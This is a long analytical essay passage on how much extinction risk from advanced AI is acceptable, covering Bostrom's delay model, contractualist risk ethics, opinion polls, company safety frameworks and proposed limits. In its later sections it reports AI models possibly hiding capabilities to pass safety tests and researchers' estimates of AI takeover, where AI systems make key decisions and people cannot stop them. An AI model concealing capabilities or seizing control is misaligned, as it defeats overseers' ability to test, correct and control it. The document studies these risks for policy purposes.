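These figures compare launching AI immediately with never launching it. Bostrom then allows for delay. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction if people launch now, r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is:

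t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. Very fast safety progress shortens the delay because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it too, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

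The short delays depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But many people are young, and most deaths among people alive today will come decades from now. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the present rate is only 0.76%. The table uses his formula to compare results for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The last row replaces death rates with the 0.1% extinction risk from other dangers and assumes that successful AI would remove it.

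| What people want to preserve | Yearly loss while waiting | Best delay | Remaining risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Present lives, actual death rate | 0.76% | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which would shorten the 11 years somewhat. But it would still be so much longer than eight months that the case for haste looks much weaker, even for someone who counts only present people.

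In Bostrom's model, people should usually wait longer if they care less about distant years, but wait less if AI would also make life much better. He also assumes that extra years lose value as lives get longer, though only mildly. Applied to plain years of life, his curve implies that people should accept a coin toss between dying now and living at least 2.6 times as long. Even with that curve, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice would be 93%.

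He expects the best time for a pause to be after developers have built a system but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself and use it to speed up safety work. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A fixed release date is less useful when developers can test the system. In one version of his model, they release it sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

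The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is 85, seriously ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours going faster. He adds that a pause could backfire if work moved to less careful countries, if chips improved so much that progress afterwards was dangerously sudden, or if a temporary ban became permanent.

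Critics mostly object to what the calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and that Bostrom puts his measure of their well-being above their actual preferences. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, commenters say that badly controlled AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. They also ask why medical research couldn't extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in such research would justify a longer wait. He also replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and wanted to work out what it implies.

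The critics are right that the 97% figure is a poor guide to what people should do. It rests on the assumptions that superintelligence is the only route to a very long life and that people must take it now or never. The calculation also counts a 19% chance of extinction, the remaining risk in the table's first row, as no worse than a plan certain to kill 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. Few people would approve such a plan.

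### How much safety does a delay buy?

Bostrom's formula also requires the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines the consequences for a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and, so that a rival can't catch up, to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger about six times. Even with all of a developer's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

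It may be best to do safety research first. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts late can follow its original schedule using a smaller share of its computers, which leaves more for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe under this plan is 8%, compared with an assumed 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

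Slowing down may not reduce the total risk unless people use the time for safety research. Delay alone doesn't reduce the transition risk of each step to a more capable system, and the danger from systems already in operation grows with every extra month.

### From 14% to one in 20 quadrillion

These break-even risks are many orders of magnitude above the limits that come from scaling up safety regulation. Extending HSE's line for industrial accidents gave a limit of about 1.2 in a trillion a year. At that limit, expected deaths are 0.01 a year, worth £10,000 at HSE's figure of £1 million per life. The limit is the same however large the activity's benefits are.

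The break-even rule can also produce extremely strict limits under different assumptions. The table's first row gives the largest risk that unlimited wealth could justify on the curve 7 − 1/c. The other rows are for an imaginary physics experiment worth $1 billion, with each life valued at $10 million.

| Assumptions | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Unlimited wealth for everyone, now or never | 1 in 7 |
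| Experiment worth $1 billion, now or never | 1 in 82 million |
| Same experiment, but a delay costing $50 million would show whether it is safe | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Same experiment and delay, counting 10^17 future lives | 1 in 20 quadrillion |

The smaller benefit accounts for a factor of about 12 million, the chance to wait accounts for a factor of 20, and the future lives account for another factor of 12 million. Regulators usually deal with activities like the one in the lower rows, where the benefits are modest, there is often a safer way to get them, and the people at risk don't face certain death if the regulator says no.

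Even a very large benefit may not justify taking a risk now if waiting would reduce the risk. Suppose a technology would prevent all of the world's 62 million deaths a year, and a one-year delay would make it completely safe. The delay is worthwhile if the risk of extinction without it is above 0.76% for someone who counts only people now alive, or above about 6 in 10 billion for someone who also counts 10^17 future lives.

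## Who may accept the risk for everyone else?

Break-even calculations treat humanity as one person gambling with their own life, but a small group would decide and everyone else would share the danger. An airline passenger chooses to take the risk and gets a holiday in return. Someone who lives far from a laboratory whose experiment might destroy the world never agreed to it, may gain nothing from it and has nowhere safer to go. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that expected utility theory treats exposing oneself to a danger for some gain the same as exposing somebody else to it for the same gain.

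### Risks that nobody agreed to

A rule that required everyone's consent would stop almost everything, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls "a society of stalemates". For example, each driver slightly raises the risk of death for people nearby, so any resident could veto anyone else's driving.

A rule permitting any risk below a fixed probability is hard to reconcile with a belief in rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that people who believe in rights think it wrong to steal even a penny. If even the smallest theft violates a right, it is unclear why a low probability should make it permissible to risk someone's life.

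Governments don't ask everyone who lives near a power station for consent, and the neighbours have no veto. But HSE's risk limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who can at least leave the job.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different basis for justifying such risks. In his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but a fair exchange can override it. A's driving endangers B, but B is also allowed to drive and endanger A, and both are better off than if neither could drive. The exchange can involve different kinds of risk. Someone who lives beside a power station may use medicines from a chemical works whose neighbours use the station's electricity. The whole system must be fair and benefit each person it puts at risk. It may also have to make up for disadvantages caused by illness or disability.

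This explains well why people may drive without holding a vote, but it applies poorly to a gamble with extinction. If a hundred countries agreed to let one another run one experiment each, with an independent 1% risk of extinction every time, humanity would probably not survive them all. A fair exchange would have to give everyone at risk a share of the benefits instead of a right to impose the same risk on others.

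Compensation afterwards is impossible too. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers it for the victims of routine activities, but after extinction there would be nobody to pay. The experimenters could pay in advance. At the rate HSE took from road schemes, a one-in-a-million risk would cost them about £1 per person, or £8.2 billion in total. This would give everyone some benefit, but the experimenters could do it without asking anyone whether they accept the risk.

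### Justifying a risk to each person

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. This test is stricter than one based on overall benefit. Objections from different people don't add up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. But when nobody knows who will be harmed, it is hard to decide what counts as a person's objection.

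Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging objections beforehand, or *ex ante*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains and criticises Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die.

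Judged afterwards, or *ex post*, a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. At least one child is practically certain to die if officials choose the second vaccine, so on this view the first is the right choice. Frick asks instead which vaccine would be best for a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so officials who choose the second can tell each family that they chose what was best for their child.

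Frick rejects a third vaccine, which would protect 999,000 children perfectly but do nothing for 1,000 whose names are known. The expected number of deaths is the same as with the second vaccine, but nobody could tell those 1,000 families that choosing the third was in their child's interest.

The problem with judging risks afterwards is that most large activities eventually kill someone. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many principles meant to avoid adding up harms still add them up under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

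Rüger replies that judging a choice by each person's prospects beforehand can permit sacrificing someone for minor benefits to others. In one case, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages with scars that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she should be spared. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, the bystander should then choose the ordinary box. Rüger thinks that hiding the victim's identity can't make this right.

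Frick admits that his view sometimes goes too far. It favours rescuing one trapped miner over spending the same money to cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners, because the trapped miner faces certain death and each future miner faces only a small risk. Frick accepts this with 100 miners, when the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 miners it would save twenty, and he thinks another principle, which counts the total loss of life, must then override the individual complaints.

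### When everyone shares one fate

Both sides of this debate assume that the children's outcomes are independent. A hypothetical fourth vaccine has a 99.9% chance of protecting every child completely and a 0.1% chance of protecting none.

| Vaccine | Each child's risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one child dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paralyses a leg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Fails independently | 0.1% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
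| 3. Fails for 1,000 known children | 100% for them, 0 for the rest | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4. Works for all or none | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Ann's prospects are the same under the fourth vaccine as under the second, so the two are equally good when judged beforehand. The fourth is far better when judged afterwards, because there will probably be no deaths and no complaints. Rüger suggests that people who judge afterwards should discount serious complaints by how unlikely they are to arise. They can then accept the fourth vaccine even though they reject the second.

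The two approaches even agree on the largest acceptable risk. If p is the chance that the fourth vaccine fails, it is worth 10(1 − p) to each child, which is more than 8 as long as p is below 20%. Judged afterwards, a failure costs each child 8 compared with the first vaccine, while choosing the first vaccine costs each child 2 if the fourth would have worked. Discounting each loss by its probability gives:

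8p < 2(1 − p), so p < 20%

This is the same as the economists' break-even rule, 1 − 8/10. When everybody shares one fate, judging the gamble for each person separately gives the same result as treating humanity as one person.

On this reasoning, an all-or-nothing gamble is easier to justify than many ordinary activities, because no one dies so that others can benefit. Suppose the villain's shot at the ordinary box had instead carried a 1-in-26 chance of killing all of Rüger's hostages, and otherwise harmed none of them. Each hostage would still have an expected well-being of 9.62, but nobody would be sacrificed to spare the others a scar. Similarly, an extinction gamble with a 1% risk will probably kill nobody, while a motorway will almost certainly kill some people to save others time.

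It may also be harder to justify. Contractualists don't count a complaint as stronger when billions of people share it, so they leave out most of what makes extinction terrible. Frick's extra principle about total loss of life only partly fixes this, since the second and fourth vaccines have the same expected deaths. To rank the fourth below the second, we have to value what the survivors would preserve, such as families, a society and later generations.

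People who were put at risk but not harmed may also have a complaint. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that actually happen and the risks people have to live under, which would let them object to the risk itself.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* would discount complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. In the case of the first atomic bomb test, the laws of nature already determined whether the air could ignite. If it could, death was almost certain for everyone, and under this view the physicists' ignorance would not have weakened anyone's complaint. If it couldn't, no one had grounds for complaint. This may be the right verdict in hindsight, but it would not have helped anyone decide in 1945 whether to run the test.

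The fact that everyone would share the same fate does little to make risking extinction acceptable. It removes the unfairness of killing some people for the benefit of others, but that unfairness was never the main objection.

### People who gain little or cannot be asked

People may share the danger equally without sharing the gains. Suppose a technology would raise the value of life from 6 to 7 for some people and do nothing for the rest. Those who gain would accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, but for everyone else any risk is a pure loss.

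Contractualists who judge beforehand compare the strength of complaints, so they would not necessarily give the second group a veto. A person who gains nothing loses 6p in expectation if the gamble goes ahead, while a person who would gain loses 7(1 − p) − 6 in expectation if it doesn't. The first complaint is weaker as long as p is below 1 in 13, so people who gain nothing might have to accept a risk of 7%. Hansson's test is harder to pass, since these people would have to benefit from the wider system of risks that includes the gamble. His answer seems better here, because whoever wants to take the gamble can usually offer them a share of the gains.

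Future people can neither consent nor impose a risk in return, and if the gamble fails, they will never exist to complain. Contractualism gives little protection even to those who will exist. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that efforts to prevent a distant catastrophe only slightly improve the prospects of any particular future person. Each of them therefore has a weak claim, and for contractualists who refuse to add claims together, the number of future people doesn't strengthen the case. Anyone who wants future lives to lower the acceptable risk needs a principle from outside contractualism, as Frick does for the thousand miners.

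### Would a majority be enough?

Even when unanimous consent is impossible, a majority vote is a weaker justification for risking extinction than for most decisions. People usually have good reason to accept being outvoted, because they can campaign to reverse the decision and may win next time. If the majority takes the risk and extinction follows, the minority never gets that chance. Requiring unanimity could also be disastrous, since one person could block a technology that would remove a greater danger.

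Any single limit will be too high for some people. Scharding (2020) argues that more cautious people could reasonably reject the limits other contractualists have proposed, and it proposes taking the population's average risk preference into account. The result depends heavily on the method of averaging. If three people would accept extinction risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the simple average is about 1 in 300, which is a third of the boldest person's limit but more than 30 times the next person's. A majority vote on the limit would settle on 1 in 10,000.

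Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to accept the risk would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to it. Voters also need to know what they are voting on. In a survey by the polling company Public First, 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence, and only 23% thought this was a good idea.

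### What pollsters have asked

Pollsters do not seem to have asked a representative sample of people what chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for stated benefits. The web page *Should we build ASI* comes closest in its wording. Visitors imagine a global vote on building a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of giving everyone a long life and great wealth and a 10% chance of killing everyone. But the page reports no results and offers only one set of odds.

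The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned the most relevant survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It polled 2,000 American adults online in autumn 2025. After reading a description of AI that far exceeds human abilities, 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it. At least 24% must have given both answers, and the questions don't show which reason they found stronger.

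On policy, 64% of survey respondents thought such AI should never be developed, or only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, including 30% who said never. Only 16% wanted development to continue through normal business or as fast as possible. The answer "only once it is safe" doesn't specify an acceptable risk, because one respondent might consider AI safe at a 1% risk of extinction and another only at one in a billion.

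Public First asked Americans about trade-offs more directly in an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, during a public debate about two Anthropic employees' estimate that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity within ten years. Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). On more advanced AI, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted to continue for the benefits. To make AI safer, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37% would take the risk to lead. The questions didn't specify how much safer a pause would make AI.

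Other polls measure belief or worry rather than acceptance of the risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Someone can think extinction is likely without accepting it, perhaps because they feel unable to prevent it. Someone else can worry about a small risk and still think it is worth taking.

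In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5% of respondents disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits. This suggests that many people are open to a trade-off, but the statement gave no probability of harm.

Pollsters could learn more by describing the same benefits to everyone and randomly varying the chance of extinction between respondents, from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion. They would also have to offer the option of waiting, which can greatly lower the risk worth taking. If about as many people accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 as accepted a risk of 1 in a billion, their answers could not support either number as a limit.

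## What limits are proposed and used for advanced AI?

A few scientists have proposed limits on the risk from advanced AI, and many companies have set their own thresholds, but no poll has settled how much risk people would accept. The companies' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do and leave out the probability of harm. The best-known proposed probability limit is about a million times lower than the risk some people in the industry think they are taking.

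### One decisive system or a series?

Whether AI is a one-time or a repeated risk depends on when people lose the ability to correct its failures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. Developers can retrain today's models or switch them off, but they would get only one attempt at the first system able to resist this, however many weaker models came before it.

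Others expect a series of models that developers can learn from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, says he thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

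Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, long expected gradual progress that people could make safe. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better training to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

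Developers also learn less from a long series of models if the models can hide their capabilities. Even a hundred reassuring tests are weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have passed them too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists such concealment among the reasons AI companies may be unable to improve safety by learning from accidents the way older industries did.

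### Probabilities, capabilities and computing power

Koessler and colleagues distinguished three kinds of threshold in 2024:

- A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of a harm.
- A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it.
- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to pick out models that need closer scrutiny.

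Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. People care about the probability of harm, but it is harder to estimate than computation or capability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator allows AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Ten groups attempt one each year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI and a 1-in-10,000 chance with a particular model's help. The model then adds about 9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, nine times the limit. Any model with that ability would need safeguards that remove at least eight-ninths of the added risk.

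Testing the model can't reveal the number of groups or their chances of success, so someone has to estimate them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that published risk estimates mostly just measure capabilities, which are only an input to a calculation like this one. The calculation is even harder for loss of control because there are no past attempts to count.

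Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI developers at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's account of the discussions has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, has little history of incidents, and has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

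That is a good reason to start early, but a weaker reason to expect reliable numbers soon. Nuclear engineers could measure how often pumps and valves failed and combine the results. AI developers fit billions of numbers to data instead of assembling a model from parts they designed, and, as Touzet and colleagues explain, they lack a complete account of the model's internal logic.

### What companies have promised

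In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that AI companies mostly govern themselves.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk or in other ways. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025 and found that none stated the risk the company would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.

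Some AI companies had defined how severe a harm they were concerned about. Elon Musk's company xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said how likely such harm could be before the company would stop. Google DeepMind had thresholds for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, but called them exploratory. It attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, even though misalignment is the danger most likely to be irreversible.

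The frameworks scored between 8% and 34% overall. These scores partly reflect the criteria SaferAI chose and adapted from older industries, but the frameworks lack probabilities regardless of how anyone weights those criteria.

Laws in the EU and California leave developers to set their own limits on risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework. The code requires them to set and justify criteria for accepting a risk, but they may define these by capabilities and need not state a probability. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, but a promise only to prevent "unacceptable" harm is so vague that it is hard to break.

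### One in 100 million a year

The best-known numerical limit comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony of 2 December 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell said that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wanted confidence that the risk from AI was no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

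This is the most lenient form of the asteroid test that physicists discussed for colliders. It matches the natural risk only if every impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid would cause extinction.

Russell also compares AI with nuclear power. According to The New World, he argues that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. Behrens and Özcan give that figure as the American limit for a large release of radioactive material. The limit for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year.

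Russell's limit for extinction doesn't follow from the nuclear comparison, though the comparison does show how strict other industries are. His limit is only 100 times stricter than his figure for a meltdown, which would be proportionate if a meltdown killed 82 million people. If a meltdown killed 10,000, the same expected loss would imply a limit of about 1.2 in a trillion for extinction, which is also the result of extending HSE's line for industrial accidents. Russell's limit allows 82 expected deaths a year. It is ten million times looser than Kent's limit for colliders, but far stricter than the risks of several per cent or more that Jones's and Bostrom's models can justify.

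A single numerical risk limit may also be too simple for AI. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell says developers should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. He told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, which would resemble aviation's tiered limits.

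### A "Compton constant" and a limit on chips

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant, and not just say they "feel good about it". The name refers to the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb test. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark thinks that if several companies agreed on a standard method, it would create political pressure for safety measures.

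This is a call to estimate the risk, and somebody would still have to choose the limit. Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, which is 300,000 times Compton's limit.

Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but they don't propose a lower probability as the legal limit. They propose that the United States and China lead an international agreement to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

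This limit on computation is much easier to enforce than a limit on probability, because inspectors can count chips. But computation is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they chose a cautious figure. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the proposed maximum. Because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computation, the agreement would also restrict some research.

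### Estimates from inside the industry

In autumn 2026, several prominent researchers gave risk estimates far above Russell's limit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Semafor reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate".

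Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. A takeover by this definition does not require extinction, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

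Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance over three years at near 50% if labs fail (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

| Source of the figure | Limit or estimate? | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
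| Russell, December 2025 | Limit | Extinction | Each year | 1 in 100 million |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Estimate | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Estimate | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Estimate | AI takeover, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Estimate | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows progress | One year | 1 in 3 |

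A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's annual limit. Comparing the full 10% with that limit would make the risk look ten million times higher. If both of Christiano's takeover estimates assume that companies take no proactive steps, they imply a 10% risk in the first year and about 25% in each of the next two, which suggests that the danger is rising.

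Nobody derived these estimates from a record of similar events. Russell testified that he knew of no source for the widely quoted figures beyond each person's best guess. But even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Russell's limit.

### What developers and lawmakers are doing

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei didn't express the new standard as a probability of harm.

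Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Their model gives a median postponement of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile, for example, if it stops someone from stealing the model. Christiano fears that after such a theft, developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.

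Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

Amodei's proposals would also let the government block a model's release, or even its training and use inside a company, if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, given the state of risk assessment. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", but an official could not check whether a model met that standard.

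Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up model evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the proposals had become law by 4 December. None of these provisions sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Without such a number, a regulator would have to decide case by case how much danger was too much.

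### Would a number help?

Companies have strong incentives to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. A limit also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, so that it doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological risk. If the limit is a number, outsiders can see when a company relaxes it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some of their commitments over time without a clear explanation, which is easier to do when commitments use words like "severe" instead of numbers.

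Checking whether a risk exceeds a limit requires a precise estimate when the risk is close to the limit, but not when a developer's own staff estimate the risk at a million times the limit.

Amodei's point about dice, that the risk depends on what people do, is compatible with setting a probability limit. The chance that a bridge will collapse also depends on how engineers build it, which is why a limit on that chance is useful to them.

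The main objection to a limit of 1 in 100 million is that no developer could show that a new kind of system met it, for the same reasons that nobody can measure very rare failures in software. The limit would therefore work as a ban for now. Russell may welcome that, but anyone who expects AI to save many lives will want a better argument for a ban than a comparison with asteroids. Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle the number. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

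A strict limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. A company could choose favourable assumptions and present the result as more precise than it is. Regulators could reduce this problem by making their own estimates, or by asking separate experts about each step towards a disaster. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. That seems sensible when the estimate is near the limit, but it does not justify going ahead when every available estimate is far above it.

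### If a rival will go ahead anyway

If one developer refuses to proceed, the danger may remain. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop, but that competitors would overtake any company that stopped alone and investors would remove its chief executive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

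Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a careless rival's has a 20% chance, independently. The total risk is 24% if both build their systems and 20% if the careful developer refuses. Refusing lowers the risk unless the careful developer's system would stop the rival from building one, in which case going ahead would cut the risk to 5%. A company that uses this argument for building needs evidence that its system could stop the rival. Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy is to encourage competitors to adopt its precautions, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

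Stelling and colleagues report that the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic allowed each company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk.

This makes sense for instructions that a terrorist could get elsewhere. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because each new system may add a new way for things to go wrong. If five developers each run an independent 5% risk, the total risk is about 23%. If any one of them stopped, the total would fall by about four percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

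The race is therefore a stronger argument against one company obeying a limit alone than against a limit for everyone. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he also supports coordinating with China on safety.

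Governments have often imposed strict limits only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan cite the United States, which introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. That could work only if people could recover from the first disaster.
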